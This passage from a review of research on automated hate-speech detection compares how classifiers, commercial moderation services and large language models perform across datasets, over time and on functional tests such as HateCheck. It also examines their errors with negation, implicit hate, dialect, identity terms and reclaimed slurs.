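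Training on Waseem and Hovy's tweets worked worst for each of the other datasets, as one would expect from the tweets' narrow range of topics and authors. The researchers instead conclude that training sets with a larger share of abusive messages transfer better. This fits the 2017 dataset, which is 77% abusive and transferred fairly well, and Waseem and Hovy's, which is 26% abusive. But the datasets also differ in other ways, and four are too few to isolate the effect of this share.

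Swamy and colleagues also trained an SVM and an LSTM, but tested each only on the dataset it was trained on. On OLID, the SVM scored 0.707, beating BERT models trained on the 2017 dataset (0.685) and on Waseem and Hovy's tweets (0.598). The LSTM scored 0.748, slightly higher than all three BERT models trained on other datasets. A site with its own labelled messages may do better with an older method trained on them than with a newer one trained on someone else's.

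Recurrent networks lost even more in some tests. Both networks that Arango and colleagues re-examined had an F1 of about 0.7 for hateful tweets in Waseem and Hovy's data, but only 0.21 or 0.22 in HatEval. Scores could fall further on another website. Arango and colleagues report that Agrawal and Awekar's network, when trained on Twitter, had an F1 below 0.10 when tested on Wikipedia or the question-and-answer site Formspring.

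The loss is sometimes smaller. *HaSpeeDe 2 @ EVALITA2020* (Sanguinetti, 2020) describes a 2020 Italian competition in which teams classified news headlines as well as messages of the same kind as the training data. The best macro-F1 was 0.809 on the messages and 0.774 on the headlines.

Training on many datasets at once might help, but a high score on merged data does not show that it does. Chapagain and colleagues, for example, split the MetaHate comments at random, so the training and test sets presumably share sources. To measure transfer, they would have needed to keep a whole source out of the training set. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, fine-tuned language models on different datasets and found that the choice of training dataset greatly affected how well a model did on the others.

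### Older and newer messages

Nobata and colleagues' experiment with a year of Yahoo comments showed a modest benefit from retraining. In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) found that AlBERTo, an Italian version of BERT, was highly sensitive to the time between its training and test messages, because online hate follows current events. Franzese and colleagues put the loss from this time gap at more than 10 to 15% of macro-F1. Adding older messages to the training set therefore doesn't necessarily help. With a suitable time window, AlBERTo improved and needed fewer labelled messages than a traditional classifier.

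Detectors work best on messages from around the time of their training data, and do worse on older messages as well as newer ones. *ParsHate* (2026) tested a version of Llama 3 on Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022. The model had learned from tweets posted between 2020 and early 2023, and it did worse on the earlier years. Training on tweets from all the years made the results more even across years.

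Prompted large language models can score lower on newer posts, even though they have no labelled training set to become outdated. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, most of them prompted, on 3,000 Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset. GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.762 on posts from 2017 to 0.603 on posts from 2022. The researchers suggest that models rely on older associations of words and fail to recognise new ones.

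Most of this fall has a simpler cause. One of the models, FLAN-T5-small, detected no hate speech in any year, and its scores for the other class reveal how many posts were hateful: about half in 2017, but only 29% in 2022. With that, one can work back from GPT-4o's published scores:

| Year | Hateful posts | F1, hateful | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.762 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
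| 2022 | 29% | 0.603 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

GPT-4o found the same share of the hateful posts in both years. Even if its false-positive rate had also stayed the same, F1 would have fallen to about 0.64 because hateful posts were rarer (the effect described in the first section). About four fifths of the decline is therefore not evidence of language change. The rest comes from a small rise in the false-positive rate, which might reflect such change.

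A second experiment in the same study gives better evidence. Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences in which the second replaced one word with a recent coinage of the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling", so the label should not change. Six of the 20 models changed it in more than 10% of the pairs, GPT-4o did so in 9.4%, and Perspective API in 2.9%. Some labels might also change if one familiar word replaced another, so the new words may not have caused all of these changes.

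The researchers also compared the models' ranking on the Reddit posts, which span several years, with their rankings on four ordinary test sets, including HateCheck and HateXplain. The correlations were between −0.15 and −0.28, and all the 90% confidence intervals included zero, so a good rank on those test sets did not indicate a good rank on the Reddit posts.

### One day on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues had three people label each tweet in HateDay, their random sample from a single day. They ran publicly available detectors on these tweets, on older academic datasets and on HateCheck, and measured performance by average precision. To calculate it, they ranked the messages from the highest detector score to the lowest, took the share of hateful messages up to and including each hateful one, and averaged these shares. If the only two hateful messages rank first and fourth, average precision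 is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75.

Across all detectors, languages and countries, the average was 0.872 on HateCheck, 0.40 on the academic datasets and 0.094 on HateDay. The results for English were:

| Detector | HateCheck | Academic datasets | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.885 | 0.388 | 0.046 |
| Best public fine-tuned model | 0.822 | 0.382 | 0.090 |
| Perspective API, identity attack score | 0.951 | 0.589 | 0.101 |

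These figures overstate how much worse the detectors became, because average precision, like precision, depends on how common hate speech is. Ranking messages at random gives an average precision roughly equal to the share that are hateful, which is about two thirds on HateCheck and 0.4% for English on HateDay. Perspective API's 0.101 on HateDay is therefore about 25 times the chance level, while its 0.951 on HateCheck is only about 1.4 times. The low figures still describe what a moderator would face, because almost everything on a real platform is harmless.

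To catch more than 80% of the hate speech, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, which for English means 5.1 million a day. If they reviewed 1%, they would catch 20% to 40% of the hate speech in most languages and countries. Platforms may do better because they have private detectors and other information, such as user reports.

The rarity of hate speech doesn't explain all the errors. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful made up an average of 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Such tweets are much more common than hate speech and contain the same swear words. The detectors also missed many attacks on political groups and on women. In two thirds of the languages and countries, political hate speech made up a larger share of HateDay than of the academic datasets.

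For each language or country, the researchers then compared the groups covered by the available datasets with the groups attacked in HateDay. The closer the match, the better the best detector did (a correlation of 0.76). The number of labelled messages showed no such link. The subject of the training messages therefore seems to matter more than their number. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were 12 samples and one contained just 31 hateful tweets, but it agrees with the results for football and for older tweets.

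### Weak detectors or incompatible labels?

A detector may score low on another dataset because it learned the wrong thing, or because it correctly learned one definition of abuse and was then tested on a different one. In the second case, a better detector would not help. Definitions can conflict sharply, as with the two Twitter datasets in the first section that label the same tweets very differently. Yuan and Rizoiu also attribute much of the poor transfer to different labelling criteria.

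The football test supports the first explanation, because no definition of sexism covers 70% of the tweets that mention football or sport. *DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) also supports it. The paper checked, for six popular datasets, whether detectors follow the definition of hate speech behind their own training data, and found gaps. Detectors can therefore go wrong even when only one definition is involved.

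Swamy and colleagues' results show where labels matter. They ran a BERT trained on OLID over the other datasets and counted how many tweets in each class it called offensive:

| Dataset | Class | Called offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | 97% |
| Founta and colleagues | Hateful | 78% |
| 2017 Twitter dataset | Hate speech | 84% |
| 2017 Twitter dataset | Offensive | 87% |
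| 2017 Twitter dataset | Neither | 31% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexist | 43% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Neither | 20% |

Most datasets label blunt insults the same way, and BERT transferred well on those, but it classified most of the sexist tweets as harmless. The table is consistent with two explanations. Many of these tweets state a prejudice politely, which arguably isn't "offensive" under OLID's rules. OLID also contains few terms of sexist abuse, so BERT had little chance to learn to recognize it.

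An experiment by Caselli and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of changing definitions from that of changing tweets, because OLID and AbusEval contain the same tweets with different labels. BERT did equally well on AbusEval whether it was trained on AbusEval's labels or OLID's, so the change of definition alone did not lower its score. When it was trained on HatEval, which has both different tweets and different labels, its macro-F1 on OLID was 0.23 lower than when it was trained on OLID itself. However, the definitions in OLID and AbusEval are fairly similar, and switching between definitions that conflict more would presumably have a larger effect.

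*A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) rules out another possibility, that the new test is just too hard. It tested two BERT-type models on misogyny after they had been trained to detect harmful language in general. They did much worse than on their original task. They improved considerably after training on examples of misogyny, so the earlier problem was a lack of suitable training data.

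These experiments suggest that the subjects and vocabulary of the training messages explain more of the drop in scores than the definitions of abuse do, at least where those definitions are similar. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect a more powerful network trained on the same messages to solve the problem.

### Which methods transferred better?

The step to transformers brought no clear improvement. Two pairs of datasets occur in both the study of fastText and the study of BERT:

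| Trained on | Tested on | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Waseem and Hovy | 0.805 | 0.876 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Founta and colleagues | 0.609 | 0.582 |
| Founta and colleagues | Founta and colleagues | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Founta and colleagues | Waseem and Hovy | 0.648 | 0.605 |

BERT led on each dataset it was trained on but trailed when tested on a different one. This doesn't show that BERT transfers worse, because the two teams used different versions of the data, and Swamy and colleagues' copy of Waseem and Hovy's tweets had only 17 racist tweets left. But the results don't support the idea that BERT's higher scores carry over to new data either.

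Larger models look more promising. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) fine-tuned several models that turn a message into a vector, and the larger ones transferred better. The researchers also tried leaving the best model, NV-Embed, unchanged and training only a linear classifier on its vectors. Compared with fine-tuning, this lowered scores by less than 2 percentage points on messages from the same dataset and by up to 7 on others. Fine-tuning therefore helped more on new data, so it did not just fit the model to the quirks of one dataset.

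Prompting avoids the quirks of a training set, but it did not perform better in the HateDay study. The best public fine-tuned models had an average precision of 0.411 over all the test sets, compared with 0.324 for Aya 23, a prompted model with 8 billion parameters. Both prompted models in the comparison were small and date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

*xList-Hate* tested a compromise, in which the detector judges a message by a checklist instead of learning the label directly. When trained on HateXplain, this detector had a slightly higher AUC on average on other datasets than on HateXplain itself, while several fine-tuned models did noticeably worse on the other datasets. However, a detector can keep its full score on new datasets and still be only moderately good on all of them. When trained on Measuring Hate Speech, the fine-tuned models still had a higher AUC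 on the other datasets than the checklist detector.

Developers can also train detectors on messages written for that purpose. *PersonaHate* (2026) used a language model to write such messages in the voices of many invented people. The best detectors trained on them had an F1 above 0.70 on three of four test sets, even though the labels differed.

The clearest measurement of a gain comes from the leave-one-out experiment in *From Specialization to Generalization*, described in the previous section. Compared with prompting alone, fine-tuning on other datasets raised Qwen3-4B's score on data from a new source by 0.06. Training on examples from the tested dataset itself raised the score by a further 0.14.

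## Which messages mislead each kind of detector?

Functional tests show which messages a detector gets wrong, which an average score doesn't. Each test is a small set of messages that checks one ability, such as distinguishing a threat from its negation. On the best-known collection of these tests, BERT misclassified most of the sentences that negate or condemn hate. Large language models tested in 2026 rarely made these mistakes, but some still missed hostility towards women. Older models did badly on slurs that the targeted groups use among themselves.

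### How HateCheck was built

HateCheck, the set of test sentences introduced in the first section, has 29 functional tests. Röttger and colleagues started with 59 abilities, taken from earlier research and from interviews with 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems catch people who quote hate speech to criticise it. The researchers left out abilities that require context beyond a single message, and those where people disagree about the right answer, such as judging humour.

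Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, including threats, slurs and hate phrased as a question. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. "I love immigrants", for example, differs by one word from "I hate immigrants", so a detector that reacts only to the word "immigrants" will misclassify one of them.

The researchers made most of the sentences by filling in templates with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators checked each of the 3,901 sentences. For 22 sentences, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these and all other sentences made from the same templates, which left 3,728 sentences, 69% of them hateful.

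### BERT and Perspective API on HateCheck

Röttger and colleagues tested four detectors. Two were BERT models, one fine-tuned on the 2017 Twitter dataset and the other on Founta and colleagues' tweets. The others were Perspective API's identity attack score, with a threshold of 0.5, and SiftNinja, a commercial filter. The table shows the percentage of sentences each detector classified correctly in some of the tests.

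| Test | BERT, 2017 dataset | BERT, Founta and colleagues | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hateful sentences* | | | | |
| Implied insult ("[Group] belong in a zoo") | 71 | 61 | 85 | 0 |
| Negated praise ("[Group] lives do not matter") | 85 | 61 | 96 | 3 |
| Missing letters ("[Group] are a cancr") | 59 | 48 | 74 | 0 |
| *Harmless sentences* | | | | |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 13 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
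| Hate quoted and condemned | 27 | 33 | 16 | 80 |
| Hate condemned without a quotation | 29 | 30 | 18 | 79 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 40 | 33 | 28 | 19 |
| Neutral mention ("I live with two [group]") | 21 | 59 | 84 | 100 |
| Praise ("I love [group]") | 22 | 53 | 54 | 100 |
| Swearing that attacks nobody | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| *All hateful sentences* | 76 | 66 | 90 | 9 |
| *All harmless sentences* | 36 | 49 | 48 | 87 |

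SiftNinja scored high on harmless sentences because it flagged almost nothing. Both BERT models had a macro-F1 of about 0.70 on test tweets from their own datasets. On HateCheck they were right 63% and 60% of the time, while flagging every sentence would have been right 69% of the time.

The BERT models correctly passed nearly all the sentences with harmless swearing, so they were not simply reacting to swear words. They had more trouble with harmless sentences about groups. Part of the reason may be that Röttger and colleagues gave hate speech extra weight in training, because it made up only 5% to 6% of the training tweets. This probably made the models flag more sentences of every kind. But one model passed almost three times as many neutral mentions of groups as the other, even though both had the same design and the same kind of weighting, so the training tweets must explain much of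 that difference.

### Test sentences written by a language model

HateCheck's sentences average nine words and have a simple structure. *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write more varied messages for 24 of the 29 tests, leaving out the five on spelling. A second language model then checked whether each message did what the test required. For negated hate, it checked that the message contained a negation and would be hateful without it. This step removed about a fifth of the 5,874 messages.

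People checked a sample of the remaining messages and agreed with the intended label for 93% of them. An expert judged that 89% tested the intended ability. But some examples are poor. One is a wish for a "transparent and fulfilling day" but is meant to test harmless words that look like slurs. Another calls for heterosexuals to be eradicated and is labelled "non-hateful", although HateCheck's definition of hate speech includes attacks based on sexual orientation.

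Jin and colleagues then tested HateBERT, which Caselli and colleagues had fine-tuned on the OffensEval tweets. It did worse on the new messages than on HateCheck's in 10 of the 13 tests of hateful messages, sometimes by as much as 30 percentage points. It missed, for example, "disabled people are never capable of achieving success". But in 7 of the 11 tests of harmless messages, it did worse on HateCheck's.

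HateBERT's average score for harmless sentences was 0.63 on HateCheck and 0.36 on the new set, and its scores for hateful sentences were also higher on HateCheck. Something about HateCheck's short template sentences seems to raise its scores whether or not they are hateful. Its high accuracy on HateCheck's hateful sentences therefore overstates how well it recognises hate.

### Large language models on the same sentences

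All four models in Wang and Song's 2026 tests had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on HateCheck. Based on the table above, the two BERT models scored 0.56 and 0.57, and Perspective API scored 0.69.

Even the weakest of the four models raised at most about 110 false alarms on all 1,165 harmless sentences. The BERT trained on the 2017 dataset raised 116 on the 133 sentences of negated hate alone. However, HateCheck has been public since 2020, and the four models may have learned from it, as Melis and colleagues suspected of Llama-3.

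MiniMax M3.1 Flash still wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it. Its written reasons described the phrase as a quotation but counted it as hate anyway. A policy that explicitly allows such quotations might help, but Wang and Song did not test one.

### Misspelled words

Character n-grams largely solved the problem of misspellings for linear classifiers, but the first neural networks went back to whole words and lost much of the benefit.

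*Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (Gao and Huang, 2017) compared a logistic regression model using character n-grams with an LSTM on Fox News comments. The logistic regression caught a misspelled insult for feminists that the LSTM missed. The LSTM in turn caught a comment saying that Black people love being victims, in which no single word is abusive.

BERT's word pieces only partly solved the problem of misspellings. On HateCheck, the BERT model trained on the 2017 dataset recognised 89% of plain expressions of hatred, 70% of sentences with two letters swapped and 59% of those with a letter missing. Perspective API recognised 99%, 89% and 74% respectively.

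Misspellings seem to mislead the newest models less. Hy4 Preview missed 32 hateful sentences about women, nine of which had unusual spellings. But it also tended to miss those nine when they were spelled normally, so the spelling was probably not the main cause. People who want to avoid detection can exploit such weaknesses.

### Negation

Linear classifiers of single words can't represent negation, as the example with "not stupid" and "not clever" showed. BERT can, but it still failed the test for negated hate. Even a network that can represent a pattern won't learn it unless doing so reduces its errors on the training messages.

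Suppose 200 training tweets contain "deserve to die" and only two of them negate it. A network that ignores the negation classifies 198 correctly. Training will do little to correct the other two, especially if it penalizes false alarms less than misses.

BERT and Perspective API may have failed this test for different reasons. The BERT trained on the 2017 dataset flagged 79% of neutral mentions, so naming a group was often enough to trigger it. Perspective API flagged only 16% of neutral mentions but 96% of negated hate, probably because it was reacting to words like "die".

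The large language models mostly solved this problem, at least on HateCheck's short sentences. They were trained on far more text in which a negation changes the meaning of what follows. The comparison doesn't show whether the additional text, the models' size or their later training made the difference.

### Abuse without abusive words

Implied abuse is harder to learn because the hostile meaning often depends on facts or stereotypes that aren't in the message. Smokey already had trouble with sarcasm, and half of the toxic Wikipedia comments that van Aken and colleagues' ensemble missed had no swear words.

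To study such messages, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues collected tweets from the accounts of American hate groups for *Latent Hatred* (2021). They used a classifier and word lists to remove most of the openly abusive tweets. Crowd workers then labelled 4,909 tweets as implicitly hateful and 13,291 as not hateful. One of the hateful tweets reads "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white." Only 3% of the hateful tweets here contain swear words, compared with 70% in the 2017 Twitter dataset. The non-hateful tweets come from the same accounts, so a classifier can't rely much on topic.

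The best SVM distinguished implicit hate from harmless tweets with an F1 of about 0.64, and BERT did so with about 0.69. BERT's lead of 0.05 is about as large as its lead on other kinds of abuse. ElSherief and colleagues also sorted the hateful tweets into six types, including irony, stereotypes and complaints that white people are the real victims. Crowd workers found these distinctions too subtle, so trained research assistants labeled the types instead, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.55 to 0.61.

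Later models improved less on messages from the dataset they were trained on than on messages from other datasets. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* reports macro-F1 scores at most 1.1 percentage points above the best earlier results when the training and test messages came from the same dataset, but up to 20 points above them when they came from different datasets. The researchers also had Llama 2 write background information about each tweet, such as relevant stereotypes. Giving BERT both this information and an estimate of the tweet's emotions helped only slightly.

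Commercial services missed many of these messages. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five services in 2024 on balanced datasets, including Civil Comments and ToxiGen. The abuse is mostly explicit in Civil Comments and mostly implied in ToxiGen, the set of statements that Hartvigsen and colleagues generated with GPT-3.

| Service | Missed, Civil Comments | Missed, ToxiGen | AUC, ToxiGen |
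|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 52% | 0.79 |
| Google Natural Language | 2% | 36% | 0.65 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28% | 64% | 0.67 |
| OpenAI moderation | 26% | about 54% | 0.87 |
| Perspective API | 21% | 75% | 0.83 |

(The published miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen is 33%, but that doesn't fit its accuracy of 70.3% and false-positive rate of 5.6%, which imply 54%.)

Google's service missed the least abuse because it flagged so many messages, including 58% of the harmless ones in Civil Comments. Perspective API missed three quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its AUC was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful statements, but it would also have flagged more harmless ones.

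Training on implied hate does not help with every kind of message. Jin and colleagues also tested a HateBERT fine-tuned on ToxiGen. It classified most of their new messages as harmless and had a macro-F1 of 0.33, compared with 0.70 for the version trained on OffensEval.

A detector's accuracy also depends on the language of the message. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) contains similar tests for Southeast Asian languages. In Tagalog, a prompted DeepSeek model recognised 71% of direct threats but only 38% of implied insults. OpenAI's o3 recognised 97% of the threats and 88% of the insults.

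### Comments that depend on the conversation

Some comments are hateful only in context. Gao and Huang give the example "Merkel would never say NO", posted below an article about a German rape law. A detector that receives only the comment lacks the information needed to recognize it as hateful.

Researchers labelled all 1,528 comments in ten Fox News discussions, 435 of them as hateful. Adding the article's title and the commenter's username raised the F1 of logistic regression from 0.517 to 0.542. Adding the title alone raised the F1 of an LSTM from 0.499 to 0.548. An ensemble that used the higher of the two classifiers' scores reached an F1 of 0.600.

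These gains may not have come from interpreting the comments in context. There were only ten article titles, and the cross-validation seems to have put comments from the same discussion in both the training and test sets. The classifier could therefore have used the title to identify the discussion and learned which articles attract more hate. It could also have learned which users post more hate, since 678 people wrote all the comments.

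As described earlier, context brought little improvement in the work by Lee and colleagues or in the work on Reddit communities, perhaps because few comments need it. In *Toxicity Detection: Does Context Really Matter?* (2020), Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that about 5% of the comments in one experiment got the opposite label when annotators saw the conversation, and found no evidence that context improved the classifiers. Because such comments are rare, even a detector that used context perfectly would raise its average score only slightly.

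A large language model can take earlier messages as part of its prompt without any change to the network. But HateCheck and GPT-HateCheck contain only single messages, so good results on them don't show how well a model uses earlier messages.

### Harmless sentences that name a group

Detectors can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, using a CNN trained on Wikipedia comments. The word "gay" occurred in about 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Bayes' rule gives the share of comments with the word that are toxic:

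P(toxic | word) = P(word | toxic) × P(toxic) / P(word)

If 10% of all comments are toxic, and a word that isn't an insult appears in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, then 60% of the comments containing that word are toxic (0.03 × 0.10 / 0.005). A classifier can then improve its training score by counting the word itself as evidence of toxicity.

To measure the effect, the researchers filled templates such as "I am [group]" and "I hate all [group]" with 50 identity terms. A fair detector should make errors equally often for each term. They then added harmless Wikipedia passages containing the most affected terms to the training data. In the example, 600 of 1,000 comments with "gay" are toxic, so adding 1,000 harmless passages with the word would lower the toxic share from 60% to 30%.

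Adding the selected encyclopedia passages reduced the differences in false-positive rates between the terms by more than a quarter, while AUC on ordinary comments stayed at about 0.96. Adding random passages did not help, so the improvement came from the choice of passages, not just from more text. Most of the bias remained, perhaps because a network can distinguish encyclopedia text from comments by its style and treat "gay" as harmless only in encyclopedia text.

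Dixon and colleagues worked at Jigsaw, but the bias persisted in Jigsaw's own service, Perspective API. In Röttger and colleagues' tests in 2020, it left most neutral mentions of groups unflagged but flagged almost half of the sentences that praised them.

Google's service had a more extreme problem in the 2024 tests. Hartmann and colleagues gave it 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, and it flagged 385. Its AUC for these statements was 0.49, no better than chance.

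### Missed hostility towards women

Errors can also leave some groups with less protection. On HateCheck's templates, the BERT trained on the 2017 dataset correctly classified 35% of the sentences about women and 69% to 74% of those about every other group. The annotators of that dataset had tended to label sexist terms as offensive rather than hateful, and Röttger and colleagues counted "offensive" as non-hateful when they trained the model, so it may have learned to treat sexist terms as non-hateful. The BERT trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets did worst on sentences about disabled people (37% correct), while Perspective API correctly classified about 80% of the sentences about each group.

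Large language models reduced these gaps but did not remove them. In Wang and Song's tests, replacing only the group changed Hy4 Preview's label for 10.5% of the hateful templates, DeepSeek Flash's for 6.2% and MiniMax M3.1 Flash's for 0.9%.

The models' written reasons suggest how the gap for women arises. Hy4 classified "I have so much disdain for these women" as personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. For 30 templates, it missed the hate speech in the version about women but recognised it in versions about other groups. In 22 of these, its written reasons described the attack on women as personal or as not targeting a group, but cited protected status for at least one other group.

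Some of these differences may be defensible. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while "that trans person" draws attention to a trait. A threat against "that woman" may therefore have nothing to do with her sex. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which clearly attacks women as a group.

### African American English

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary. Two studies in 2019 found that detectors flagged it more often than other English.

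Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained logistic regression classifiers on five Twitter datasets and ran them on other tweets that a program had sorted by dialect. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset flagged about 17% of the tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with about 7% of those in standard American English. The classifiers trained on the other datasets were also biased. Nobody had labelled the new tweets, so these rates alone don't show how many of the flags were wrong.

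In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues tested classifiers on labelled tweets. A classifier trained on the 2017 dataset flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, but fewer than 10% of those in white-aligned English.

When researchers told annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English, the annotators were less likely to label it offensive. Some of the bias therefore comes from people who judge a tweet without knowing how its writer uses words. Researchers also add to the bias when they collect tweets, because they search for words that are insults in one dialect and ordinary in another.

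### Should developers correct the labels or the model?

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to correct the model. A second network tries to work out the dialect from the numbers that the detector computes for each tweet. In outline, training minimises

detector's loss = error on abuse − λ × second network's error on dialect

so the detector does better if the second network can't recognise the dialect. The developer uses λ to choose how much this counts. The method substantially reduced false alarms on African American English and made the detector only slightly worse overall.

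In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that existing corrections to models and training sets had a limited effect. As an alternative, they had a language model translate tweets from African American English into white-aligned English and relabelled each tweet according to how a classifier judged the translation. This weakened the link between dialect and toxicity more than changing the model did, although a translation can lose part of a tweet's meaning.

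The case for correcting the labels is stronger. A model trained on wrong labels can become fair only by departing from those labels, and if the test labels are also wrong, a fairer model can look less accurate. But even correct labels don't remove every source of bias, because a group's name can still predict abuse, as it did in the Wikipedia comments.

### Reclaimed slurs

Some groups have adopted slurs against them as terms of pride or friendship. HateCheck has 81 sentences that use slurs this way, and BERT's results on them suggest that it learned one label per slur. The model trained on the 2017 dataset correctly labelled 89% of the sentences with a reclaimed form of the n-word as not hateful, but none of the sentences with either of two anti-gay slurs. The model trained on Founta and colleagues' dataset of tweets mislabelled all the sentences with the n-word form. Both models had the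 same design, so the difference probably comes from how the annotators of each dataset labelled these words.

Reclaimed slurs still cause errors in newer models. Of the 13 harmless sentences about Black people that GLM-5.3-Flash flagged in Wang and Song's tests, eight contained a reclaimed slur.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied the problem in 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the affected community had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or hostile way. The researchers compared these judgments with the output of Perspective API, four general language models and four moderation systems. Most of these tools, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, date from 2024 or earlier.

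Agreement between the systems and the annotators' majority vote, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, kappa was negative for nearly every system and reached 0.04 at most. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use.

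The comparison may be too hard on the systems. The annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the group, which removes much of the ambiguity, but the description of the models' task doesn't mention this assumption. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 also answered a different question, whether the text was harmful. Still, a moderation service often has no information about the writer either.

Adding definitions to the prompt brought GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the annotators but made Llama 3.1 worse. The reasons the models gave for both labels also began to repeat words from the prompt, such as "identity" and "camaraderie".

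The researchers changed the policy for ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, to state that reclaimed language is allowed. The model's F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute this to lower harm scores for all posts rather than a better ability to distinguish reclaimed uses from hostile ones. However, the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and only 0.06 for hostile ones, so the model may have become slightly better at distinguishing them. It also became more likely to miss hostile uses.
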